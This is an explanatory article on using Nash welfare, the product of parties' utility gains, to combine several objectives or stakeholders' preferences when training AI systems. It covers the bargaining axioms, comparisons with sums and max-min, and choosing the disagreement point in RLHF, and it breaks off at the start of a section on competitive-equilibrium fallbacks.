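# Combining several objectives or agents' utilities in training with Nash welfare

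## Nash welfare and the other ways to combine utilities

Nash welfare combines the utilities of several parties into a single number by multiplying them together, each measured from a stated zero. An outcome therefore scores well only if every party does fairly well. The mathematician John Nash derived the rule in 1950 to answer the economic question of what bargain two rational people should strike. Network engineers later adopted it to share bandwidth, and machine-learning researchers now use it to train one system on several reward signals, such as accuracy and brevity, or on behalf of several people who want different things. Some authors use the product and others its root, the geometric mean, which always ranks outcomes in the same order. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the geometric mean and point out that its logarithm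 is the objective known elsewhere as proportional fairness.

### Why training needs one number

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. The system chooses its actions or responses by a rule called a policy. Here, a policy's "return" means the expected total reward it collects over an episode, since both the policy and its surroundings can involve chance.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that policies can be ranked by their returns when there is one reward signal, but not in general when there are several, because each policy then has a list of returns. Some policies can still be compared. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every party and strictly better for at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, which means that no party can gain from a switch without another losing.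 This criterion rules out wasteful policies, but it usually leaves many others and doesn't rank them.

A training algorithm needs a rule for whether each update counts as an improvement. A welfare function provides one by combining all parties' utilities into a single number to maximize. By far the most common welfare function is a weighted sum. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) describes it as the usual choice of people who design reinforcement-learning systems, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes it as a standard approach for language models, where the trainer multiplies each response's scores by fixed weights and adds them up before computing any update.

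The choice of formula matters even in tiny cases. Suppose that only three policies are available to a system serving two parties, with the returns below. (A "party" may also be an objective such as brevity; the arithmetic is the same.)

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| P2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| P3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |

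All three policies are Pareto optimal. The sum is highest at P1, the product at P2 and the minimum at P3. Training on the sum therefore produces a system that does almost nothing for party 2. Training on the minimum produces P3, where party 1's utility is a quarter lower than at P2 and party 2's is an eighth higher.

The feasible set contains every list of utilities that some available policy can produce. If the system can toss a coin at the start of an episode to choose between P1 and P2, its expected returns are (8, 2.5), halfway between the two. Allowing every such lottery adds the straight lines between the points and the area they enclose. This makes the set convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. Allowing lotteries doesn't change any of the three winners in the table.

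### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can collaborate to mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, that each can accurately compare his own desires, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. Their options include gambles, so a man might compare a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac with getting a Buick for sure. If his rankings are consistent in a few specified ways, a numerical utility can represent them. The utility of a gamble is then the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

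This kind of utility has no natural scale or zero. If $u$ represents a person's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Nash fixed the zero by assigning it to the disagreement point, the outcome in which the two people do not cooperate. He left each person's scale arbitrary, so his model gives no way to tell whether one person gains more than the other.

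He then plotted the utilities of all available outcomes in the plane and assumed that they form a convex and compact set. The set is convex because the outcomes include lotteries. Compactness means that the set is bounded and includes its edge, so any continuous function of the utilities, such as their product, has a maximum on it. He also set aside cases in which the two could not both gain.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, translates the set-up to reinforcement learning. The feasible set becomes the set of achievable returns, and the disagreement point becomes the return each party gets if cooperation fails. He adds that designers must specify this fallback return but usually leave it implicit. Choosing it is a separate problem, since changing it can change which policy has the largest product of gains over the fallback.

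For any number of parties, the theorem rests on four axioms, here in the form that Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, gives them:

1. Pareto optimality. No feasible outcome dominates the solution.
2. Symmetry. Renumbering the parties only renumbers their utilities in the solution, so the parties' names carry no weight.
3. Scale invariance. If someone re-expresses a party's utility by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant, the solution stays the same outcome, re-expressed in the new units.
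4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the old solution and the disagreement point, the old solution remains the solution.

Nash himself numbered only three conditions for the solution. Scale invariance was already part of what he meant by a utility, and his version of the first axiom was slightly weaker, excluding only outcomes on which both people could improve. The theorem is that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. Writing $u_i$ for the utility of party $i$ and $d_i$ for its disagreement value, the rule chooses the feasible outcome with every $u_i > d_i$ that maximizes

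$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i).$$

This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution.

The three policies illustrate the proof. With $d = (0, 0)$ and lotteries allowed, P2, with returns (6, 4), has the largest product. By scale invariance, dividing party 1's returns by 6 and party 2's by 4 doesn't change which point has the largest product. This puts P2 at (1, 1), P1 at (1.67, 0.25) and P3 at (0.75, 1.125). The rescaled returns sum to 2 for P2, 1.92 for P1 and 1.88 for P3. No feasible point can have a sum above 2. If one did, a short step from (1, 1) towards it would stay inside the convex set and raise the product above 1, which contradicts P2 having the largest product.

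So the whole feasible set lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. Nash then drew a large square around the set, with one side on that line and the diagonal $u_1 = u_2$ as its axis of symmetry. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry would put the solution on the diagonal, and Pareto optimality would put it at (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is its solution too. Undoing the rescaling gives P2. The argument needs convexity because the short step might otherwise leave the set, and it needs the fourth axiom to carry the solution over from the square to the real feasible set.

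Nash illustrated his solution with a barter between Bill and Jack, using a table of what each item is worth to each of them. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and keeps his box, while Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife and keeps his hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill had kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum (18 against 17) but a lower product (56). But Nash described the utility functions in his table as arbitrary, and under his assumptions comparing the sums is meaningless, because doubling all of Jack's numbers would represent Jack's preferences just as well.

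*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) separates two interpretations of the theorem. Nash meant his rule as a description of where rational bargainers will end up. One can also read it as a prescription for the award a good arbitrator would make, in which case the axioms must be defended as requirements of fairness or good sense. Nobody bargains when a developer trains a policy, so only the second interpretation applies. Whether the axioms should be accepted as such requirements is a separate question.

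Dropping symmetry while keeping the other axioms allows each gain to have its own exponent $p_i$. The rule then maximizes $\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{p_i}$, where the exponents sum to one. Kıbrıs calls $p_i$ the party's bargaining power. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) uses this version for networks that learn a main task with the help of side tasks, because the main task matters more than the others.

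### The isoelastic family and its rivals

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family with a single dial. For $M$ parties with positive utilities $v_1, \dots, v_M$, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, write the isoelastic family as

$$W_\alpha(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha} \ \text{ for } \alpha \le 1,\ \alpha \ne 0, \qquad W_0(v) = \Big(\prod_{m=1}^{M} v_m\Big)^{1/M}.$$

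$W_\alpha$ is the average at $\alpha = 1$ and the geometric mean, hence Nash welfare, at $\alpha = 0$. It approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity. The geometric mean is the formula's limit at zero because $v^\alpha$ is close to $1 + \alpha \log v$ when $\alpha$ is near zero, so the logarithm of $W_\alpha$ tends to the average of the logarithms. Lowering $\alpha$ gives more weight to whoever has least. In the running example, P1 wins only for $\alpha$ above roughly 0.77 and P3 only below roughly −4.7. P2 wins everywhere in between, so its selection does not depend on using exactly Nash welfare.

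*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) calls the same family power means. It studies a learner who repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, and it treats each round as a party. It has to assume that no option has a negative expected reward because the geometric mean, unlike the average, needs non-negative inputs.

Linear weighting multiplies each utility by a fixed weight and adds the results; equal weights give the plain average. In the example, any weighting that counts party 2 between 4/3 and 3 times as heavily as party 1 selects P2. More generally, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when randomized policies make the set of achievable returns convex, every Pareto-optimal point is optimal under some linear weighting. That weighting may not select the point uniquely, though. The coin toss between P1 and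 P2, worth (8, 2.5), is optimal under weights of 3 and 4, but so are P1, P2 and every other mixture of the two.

Without lotteries, linear weighting can miss some policies whatever the weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the policies that linear weighting can select as those on the convex hull, the outer boundary traced by a taut string around the points. If P2 gave (6, 3.5) instead of (6, 4), it would lie just inside this boundary, between P1 and P3. No positive weights would then select it, although its product, 21, would still be the largest of the three.

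Max-min, which economists call the egalitarian rule, maximizes the utility of the worst-off party, or that party's gain over the disagreement point. Like the sum, it requires the parties' utilities to be in comparable units. Suppose party 2's returns are recorded in units half as large, so that P1, P2 and P3 become (10, 2), (6, 8) and (4.5, 9). The policies are the same, but the highest sum moves from P1 to P2, and the highest minimum moves from P3 to P2. All three products double, so their order stays the same. Nash welfare is the only member of the isoelastic family whose ranking never changes when one party's units are rescaled.

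There is another way to be indifferent to units. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's set of axioms with a different one that also leaves a unique solution: every party receives the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had, and that fraction is as high as possible. With lotteries, the solution in the example follows P1 about 27% of the time and P2 otherwise, for returns of about (7.08, 3.19), or 71% of each party's best. The axiom they gave up was the fourth, and Kıbrıs explains the substitute. If new options appear and the other parties' best possible payoffs stay as they were, the remaining party should not end up worse off, which can happen under Nash's rule. (Garrido-Merchán's summary table lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as not scale invariant. That is a slip, since a change of units affects a party's gain and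 its largest possible gain alike, and Kıbrıs has scale invariance among the axioms that characterize the rule.)

### The weight on each party's gradient

A product is awkward to optimize directly, and nearly everyone takes its logarithm first. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the same policy comes out on top. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy, $J_i(\theta)$ for party $i$'s return and $d_i$ for its disagreement value. The objective becomes

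$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log\big(J_i(\theta) - d_i\big),$$

and, by the chain rule, its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which $L$ rises fastest, is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{1}{J_i(\theta) - d_i}\,\nabla J_i(\theta).$$

Party $i$'s own gradient is therefore weighted by $1/(J_i - d_i)$, the reciprocal of its current gain. With $d = (0, 0)$, the weights at P1 are 0.1 for party 1 and 1 for party 2, so for small changes the trainer should accept a loss of up to ten units for party 1 per unit gained by party 2. At P2 the weights are 1/6 and 1/4, and the limit drops to 1.5 units. In general, a small change is an improvement when the percentage increases in the parties' gains add up to more than the percentage decreases. The weighted version of the rule uses $p_i/(J_i - d_i)$ instead. Shamsian and colleagues differentiate the same logarithmic objective, but their utilities measure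 each task's progress in a single parameter update, whereas $J_i$ measures a whole policy.

Training on Nash welfare can therefore be seen as linear weighting with weights that the trainer recomputes as the returns change. With the weights fixed at 1/6 and 1/4, P2 has the highest weighted sum, at 2, against 1.92 for P1 and 1.88 for P3. These are the rescaled sums from Nash's proof. In a convex problem, then, some fixed linear weighting always has the Nash solution among its optima, but computing the weights requires knowing the solution.

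The weight can also cause numerical problems, because it grows without limit as a party's return falls towards its disagreement value. Below that value, the logarithm is undefined and the weight is negative. Vazirani describes an early case in mobile telephony. Third-generation base stations divided a wireless channel among users by taking gradient steps on the sum of the logarithms of their data rates, a method that Qualcomm built into its chip sets. Some users at times got unacceptably low rates, so engineers let each user set a minimum rate $c_i$ and changed the objective to the sum of $\log(v_i - c_i)$, where $v_i$ is the user's utility. The gradient method then became unstable, because the running estimate of $v_i$ could come very close to $c_i$ or fall below it.

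### Other ideas that carry Nash's name

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Unlike Nash welfare, it does not combine the players' utilities, and it can be bad for everyone. In the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other, though both would be better off if neither did. This cannot happen with the Nash bargaining solution, because Pareto optimality is one of its axioms, so no other feasible outcome is better for every player.

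The Nash bargaining solution is connected to Nash equilibrium. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived a cooperative solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. In one such game, described by Kıbrıs, each player demands a payoff. If the two demands are jointly feasible, both players receive them. If not, the players get their disagreement payoffs with probability $p$ and their demands otherwise. As $p$ approaches one, the equilibrium approaches the bargaining solution. This gives some support to the claim that real bargainers might reach the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains. It doesn't apply to a developer who maximizes Nash welfare with a single policy, because there are no players bargaining with each other.

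"Nash learning from human feedback" is also an equilibrium method. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and trains the policy against its scores. This assumes that a single score can represent the comparisons, but people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no score can reproduce such a cycle. Munos and colleagues formulated Nash learning as a two-player preference game, and Zhong and colleagues cite it among the approaches that drop this assumption. The method looks for an equilibrium of the game between competing policies and uses neither a product of utilities nor a disagreement point.

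## Arguments for and against multiplying utilities

Nash's axioms determine a single outcome, but training also requires ranking all the other policies. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for such a ranking and prove that only Nash welfare satisfies them all. The result relies mainly on one of the four, so the case for multiplying utilities largely depends on whether that axiom is acceptable.

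### Four axioms for ranking policies

Mandal and Gan consider $n$ parties, each with its own reward function, and a fairness measure $W$ that gives every policy a number. They measure each party's return from zero. Their axioms are:

1. Pareto optimality. A policy that Pareto-dominates another has the higher $W$.
2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each party's returns under them. If a switch doubles party 1's return and halves party 2's in two different problems, $W$ must judge it the same way in both.
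3. Anonymity. Renumbering the parties doesn't change $W$.
4. Continuity. If a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two ranks exactly level with it.

The second axiom combines Nash's scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the ratios do not depend on a party's units or on a third option.

For two parties, the axioms imply that policies should be ranked by the product of the parties' returns. If two policies have equal products, switching from one to the other multiplies party 1's return by some number $k$ and party 2's by $1/k$. Switching from returns of $(1, k)$ to $(k, 1)$ multiplies them by the same factors, so the second axiom requires the same verdict on both switches. But $(1, k)$ and $(k, 1)$ differ only in how the parties are numbered, so they tie by anonymity. Policies with equal products therefore tie, and by Pareto optimality a policy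 with a larger product ranks above them.

This shortcut doesn't need continuity. Mandal and Gan adapt a 1979 proof by Kaneko and Nakamura, which uses continuity to match every list of returns with a list that gives all parties the same amount. They then apply Dale Osborne's lemma that any ranking which rises with every return and doesn't depend on the units must order the lists by a product of powers of the returns. Anonymity makes the powers equal. The proof covers only strictly positive returns. At zero the ratios are undefined, and the product violates Pareto optimality, since $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ both have a product of zero.

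Minimum welfare violates the Pareto optimality axiom because it ranks $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ equally. It also violates the second axiom, as does generalized Gini welfare, which sorts the parties from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off. In one of Mandal and Gan's examples, party 1 earns 1 from action a and nothing from action b, while party 2 earns 1/4 from a and 3/4 from b. The table compares a policy that mixes the actions evenly with one that chooses a three-quarters of the time, before and after multiplying party 2's rewards by four. The Gini weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

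| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Minimum | Gini | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mostly a | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| Even mix, party 2 × 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Mostly a, party 2 × 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.938 | 1.125 |

The change of units reverses the order under the minimum and the Gini measure but not under the product. Other Gini weights also fail. (For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Mandal and Gan's separate example doesn't produce the reversal they claim. Multiplying party 2's rewards by eight in the example above does the job: it turns a tie into a strict preference for the even mix.)

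These failures matter only to someone who accepts the second axiom. If both returns are minutes of waiting time saved, the units are already comparable, and the axiom discards this information. Under the axiom, doubling one party's return from 100 to 200 exactly offsets halving another's from 2 to 1. A utilitarian would welcome that trade, and someone who gives priority to the worst off would refuse it.

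### Agreement without comparing utilities

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends multiplying utilities because different parties' utilities usually lack comparable units. He calls his wider approach geometric rationality, after the geometric mean. He argues that to combine utilities, a group may have to settle each party's weight, the zero point of its utility and the size of its units. A weighted sum depends on the weights and units, the minimum on the zeros and units, and the product only on the weights and zeros. Garrabrant sees some prospect of settling the weights and zeros, but knows no principled way to settle the units.

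A party that can choose its own units can therefore control the outcome under the sum or the minimum, but not under the product. In the earlier example with three policies, party 2 can secure its favourite, P3, under the sum by multiplying its utilities by 100. Under the minimum, it can do so by dividing them by 100, which makes it look badly off under every policy.

Garrabrant also uses the product to reconcile maximizing the sum of utilities with maximizing the minimum. If lotteries are available and everyone can gain, utilities can be rescaled so that both rules recommend the Nash solution. The rescaling gives every party a utility of 1 at that solution, as when Nash rescales P2 to (1, 1) in his proof.

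A result in Mandal and Gan's paper gives the protection a number. Let $V_i^*$ be party $i$'s return under the Nash policy and $V_i$ its return under any other policy. A small move towards the other policy changes the sum of the logarithms at the rate $\sum_i (V_i - V_i^*)/V_i^*$. At a maximum this can't be positive, so

$$\sum_i \frac{V_i}{V_i^*} \le n.$$

No single ratio can then exceed $n$, so each party gets at least $1/n$ of the most that any policy could give it. Mandal and Gan state a weaker version that uses the party's return under the max-min policy instead of its best possible return, and they prove that even this bound is tight.

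Their example also shows how weak the guarantee can be. Suppose that one action gives each of ten parties 0.01, while another gives nine of them 1 and the tenth almost nothing. A max-min policy always takes the first action. The Nash policy takes the second about 90% of the time, which raises nine parties to about 0.9 and cuts the tenth to about 0.001. Because the Nash policy ignores units, it also gives no extra weight to a party with much more at stake than the others.

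### Harsanyi's theorem and the coin toss

The strongest argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each party's and the group's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the group agrees with the parties whenever they are unanimous. He proved that the group must then maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

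If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too, so the group's utility depends only on the list of the parties' expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two lotteries gives each party the average of its two expected utilities. By the expected-utility axioms, it also gives the group the average of its two utilities, and a biased coin gives the corresponding weighted averages. The group's utility must therefore change at a constant rate along every straight line between two lists, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this. Unanimity rules out negative weights, but the theorem does not otherwise determine them.

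A group that maximizes the product of expected utilities breaks these axioms. Suppose option A gives two parties utilities of 9 and 1, and option B gives them 1 and 9. Each option has a product of 9. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each party an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25, so the group strictly prefers the toss to either option. An expected-utility maximizer would value the toss at the average of A and B, so it couldn't prefer the toss to both.

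The group could instead multiply the utilities in each final outcome and then average the products. The toss is then worth 9, like A and B, and the expected-utility axioms hold. But if option C gives each party 4 for certain, its product is 16, so the group chooses C over the toss even though both parties prefer the toss.

Garrabrant accepts the conflict and rejects the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options can't change which one is preferred. He gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must choose a city. The utilities here are invented for illustration.

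| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

For a couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston, the product of their utilities favours Boston. Now suppose that Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which the couple would accept. Planning on Atlanta as the fallback gives expected utilities of (1.2, 8.2), with a product of 9.84. Planning on Boston gives (1, 8.6), with a product of 8.6. The couple should therefore plan on Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case that they move to California.

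Critics can reply that this exposes the couple to exploitation. If the job falls through and they multiply their utilities again, they will go back to preferring Boston and would pay to undo their plan. Garrabrant answers that they should keep to the plan. That prevents the loss, but it makes their choice depend on a job that no longer exists. A couple with the same utilities who never had the job prospect would choose Boston.

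### A procedure, or a weighted sum after all

One can defend the product as a procedure for settling disputes rather than as an expression of the group's preference. The expected-utility axioms describe a consistent chooser, but a group may only need a procedure that its members can accept. On this view, tossing a coin between A and B is a fair way to settle a dispute, without anyone claiming that the group likes coin tosses. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the group has expected-utility preferences of its own.

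This defence suits a developer who fixes a policy once, before anyone knows how events will turn out. It is weaker if the developer retrains the system after part of the outcome is known, because the developer is then in the couple's position. Another drawback is that, if the product is only a procedure, a higher product doesn't by itself show that an outcome is better for the group.

Another defence is that the Nash solution also maximizes a weighted sum, with weights $1/V_i^*$, if the feasible set is convex and every party gains. At the couple's plan, Alice's weight is 1/1.2 and Bob's is 1/8.2, which give California a score of 2.05, Atlanta 1.79 and Boston 1.20. Keeping these weights resolves the couple's difficulty, because they then obey the expected-utility axioms and still choose Atlanta when the job falls through.

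But the weights depend on which options are available. When the only options are Atlanta, Boston and lotteries between them, the Nash solution weights Alice's utility twice as heavily as Bob's. Adding a chance of California raises that to almost seven times. Harsanyi's group would use the same weights for both decisions.

The weighted sum also gives no reason to prefer the coin toss. At (5, 5) the two weights are equal, so A, B and the toss all have the same weighted sum. A trainer who used those weights could therefore settle on A, which leaves party 2 with a utility of 1. Without lotteries, there may be no weights for which the Nash solution maximizes the weighted sum.

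### How people judge compromises

Much of this dispute is about what seems fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgments follow the sum or the product of utilities. They asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or extra years of life.

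In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The researchers sampled 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals, along with others in which they agreed. Some participants saw a bar chart whose areas represented the sums, some saw three-dimensional boxes whose volumes represented the products, and others saw both or neither. Each condition had 102 participants, all US adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. To take part, they had to pass a chart-reading test, which only 646 of 3,239 people did. The table shows their choices in the scenarios where the two rules disagreed, out of 216 responses per condition.

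| Visual aid | Product's choice | Sum's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would match each rule 33% of the time. The product did best with the area chart, which illustrates the sum, so the charts probably didn't steer people towards the product. The charts did help people understand the task. Where both rules gave the same answer, 42% of responses without a chart matched it, compared with 64% to 76% of responses with one.

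However, the main scenarios are a poor test of the product against other egalitarian rules. With only the values 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product have different outright winners only when a proposal worth 101 to two groups and 1 to the third competes with one worth 51 to all three. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), and the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). Every response counted for the product was therefore a choice of the equal split, which also has the higher minimum.

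Moore and colleagues found the same trend in a second set, with benefits drawn at random between 1 and 101, and they report a strong preference for the product over the minimum. They also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. At two settings of the penalty, it always gave the same result as the product, so the data can't distinguish the two rules at those settings. The study also doesn't test the main arguments above, because all three groups' benefits were in the same units and no participant could choose a lottery.

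Moore and colleagues also estimated how often the choice of rule matters. The sum and the product gave different results in 89 of 12,600 comparisons built from a survey about self-driving-car dilemmas, and in 3 of 291 built from ratings of everyday conduct. For a third dataset, of values for and against various actions, the paper prints a rate of 15%, but its counts, 1,521 of 98,694, give 1.5%. They call these figures rough estimates because they depend heavily on how one turns the data into utilities.

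Language models from 2023 and early 2024 judged the same scenarios, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. Where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the option with the largest product even more often than people did. But in the main scenarios where the rules agreed, it did better than chance only when the prompt described the product calculation. GPT-4 could usually identify the largest sum or product when asked for it directly, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure. The smaller models matched people's judgments even less closely.

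## Choosing the zero point and the units

Changing the units of a party's utility does not affect which policy maximizes Nash welfare, but changing the disagreement point can, and human feedback does not determine that point.

### What the product ignores

In the earlier example with three policies, suppose that someone multiplies party 2's returns by 100.

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 × 100 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
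|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 | 10 |
| P2 | 6 | 400 | 406 | 2,400 | 6 |
| P3 | 4.5 | 450 | 454.5 | 2,025 | 4.5 |

This changes the policy with the highest sum from P1 to P3, while P2 still has the highest product. The policy with the highest minimum changes from P3 to P1, because party 1 now has the lower number under every policy.

Unlike changing the units, changing the zero point can change which option has the highest Nash welfare. The next table shows the product of the two gains in the original units, with party 2's disagreement value fixed at 0 and only party 1's varied.

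| Party 1's disagreement value | P1 | P2 | P3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 64 | 65.25 | P3 |
| 0 | 10 | 24 | 20.25 | P2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | excluded | P1 |

P3 drops out of the last row because it gives party 1 less than 5. Any of the three policies can win, depending on the zero point, because the product responds to percentage changes in gains. Switching from P2 to P1 raises party 1's gain by a quarter if its zero is at −10, by two-thirds if the zero is at 0, and multiplies it by five if the zero is at 5. The better a party's fallback, the more influence it therefore has on the result. This makes sense among real bargainers, because someone with a good alternative can hold out for more. Nobody can hold out in a training run, so the developer needs some other reason for its choice of zero point.

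The change is gradual if the system can mix policies at random. The solution stays at P2 while party 1's disagreement value is between −6 and 2/3. As the value rises above 2/3, the solution gives P1 more probability. At a value of 5, it uses P1 about 54% of the time and P2 otherwise.

A common offset for both parties also matters. Adding a constant $C$ to every return gives

$$(u_1 + C)(u_2 + C) = C^2 + C(u_1 + u_2) + u_1 u_2.$$

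The first term is the same for every policy, and the second outweighs the third when $C$ is large, so the product ranks policies almost as the sum does. In the example, P1 has the highest product for any $C$ above 14.

Adding a constant $C$ to the returns also makes the result depend on units again. With $C = 20$, the products are 630 for P1, 624 for P2 and about 600 for P3, so P1 ranks first. If party 2's returns are multiplied by 100 before the 20 is added, the products become 3,600, 10,920 and 11,515, and P3 ranks first. Scale invariance holds only when the disagreement point is rescaled along with the returns.

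### What human comparisons leave out

The standard model of the human comparisons used in RLHF, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers response $a_1$ to response $a_0$ for prompt $s$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0))}},$$

where $R$ is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards appears. Adding a constant to $R$ changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can reveal it. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. Averaged over prompts, it amounts to one unknown number for each party, and that number shifts the party's zero.

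The data do constrain the units, because in this model a reward difference of 1 always means that people choose the better response 73% of the time. But this measures how consistently people choose rather than how much they care. A group whose members often disagree will have small reward differences even on a question that matters greatly to it. This is a reason to use the product, which ignores such differences in scale.

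Zhong and colleagues prove guarantees for learning one policy from several groups' comparisons, and they set the missing constant by assumption. Each party's reward is a weighted sum of the response's features plus a constant $C_0$, which is the same for all parties. The size of the weights is at most $B$ and the size of the features is at most $L$, so the weighted sum lies between $-BL$ and $BL$. They set $C_0$ above $BL$, which keeps every value positive and the geometric mean well defined. They state that $C_0$ cancels from every comparison, but that changing it may change the welfare-maximizing policy and that their guarantees depend on it.

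As the arithmetic above shows, a larger $C_0$ makes the result more like that of the plain sum, including the sum's dependence on units. A constant large enough to keep the logarithm defined may also be unrelated to what a party would get without an agreement.

A developer can avoid the unknown constant by using a real policy as the fallback. If $d_i$ is party $i$'s return under some policy $\pi_0$, scored by the same reward model, the constant appears in both $J_i(\pi)$ and $J_i(\pi_0)$ and cancels from the gain. The developer then has to choose $\pi_0$.

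### Candidates for the fallback

Zero is the simplest choice, and it suits rewards that count something. If the return is the amount of data a network delivers to a user, zero means the user gets nothing. A learned reward has no natural zero. If the reward consists of penalties, all returns are negative and the plain product can rank policies backwards. Returns of (−3, −3) have a product of 9, while (−1, −1), which is better for both parties, has a product of 1.

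Another candidate is the reference policy, meaning the model as it stands before this stage of training. The developer already has it, and any policy that qualifies as a solution improves on it for every party. However, the model may already favour one party. If it gives party 1 a return of 5 and party 2 a return of 0, the last row of the table applies, and maximising the product selects P1, which is the best policy for party 1 and the worst for party 2. If the reference policy is P1 itself, no other policy is better for party 1, so none improves on it for both parties. In practice, all gains are also zero at the start of training, where the logarithm is undefined.

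The developers of a "moral parliament", a model in which representatives of different ethical views divide a budget, ran into this problem when they tried Nash bargaining. They reported informally that the results were very sensitive to the default, and that real bargains could be rare under plausible defaults. Their first default gave each representative a share of the budget to spend as they liked. Because there were often options well suited to each view, every representative could prefer this default to any compromise. Using a neutral zero instead did produce compromises, but many of the representatives would have preferred their own share. The developers gave no figures, so their account doesn't show how common the problem is.

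If the default is a coin toss for the right to choose among the three policies, party 1 would choose P1 and party 2 would choose P3, for expected returns of (7.25, 2.75). None of the three policies gives both parties more than this. If mixtures are available, the Nash solution is a mixture of P1 and P2 worth about (7.46, 2.91), a small improvement for both. Neither units nor constants affect this default, but the developer would have to train a separate policy for each party to find it.

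Game theorists often use as the zero point the payoff that a party can guarantee itself whatever the others do, so that nobody can end up worse off than they could have ensured alone. But this payoff depends on what the parties could do to one another. People whose feedback trains a language model take no actions in the training problem, so the developer would have to invent a game for them.

Setting the zero point at what each party gets without an agreement can also reward threats. Suppose two parties must agree on how to divide 10 units or get nothing, and each party's utility is the number of units it gains or loses. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. If party 1 could threaten to destroy 4 units that party 2 already owns, party 2's payoff without an agreement would fall to −4, and party 1 would get 7 of the 10 units. If party 1 could threaten to destroy 10 units, it would get all 10.

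### A competitive equilibrium as the fallback

A milder assumption is that without an agreement, each party would pursue its own interests but not try to hurt the others. The fallback is then a Nash equilibrium. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, build an optimizer on this idea.

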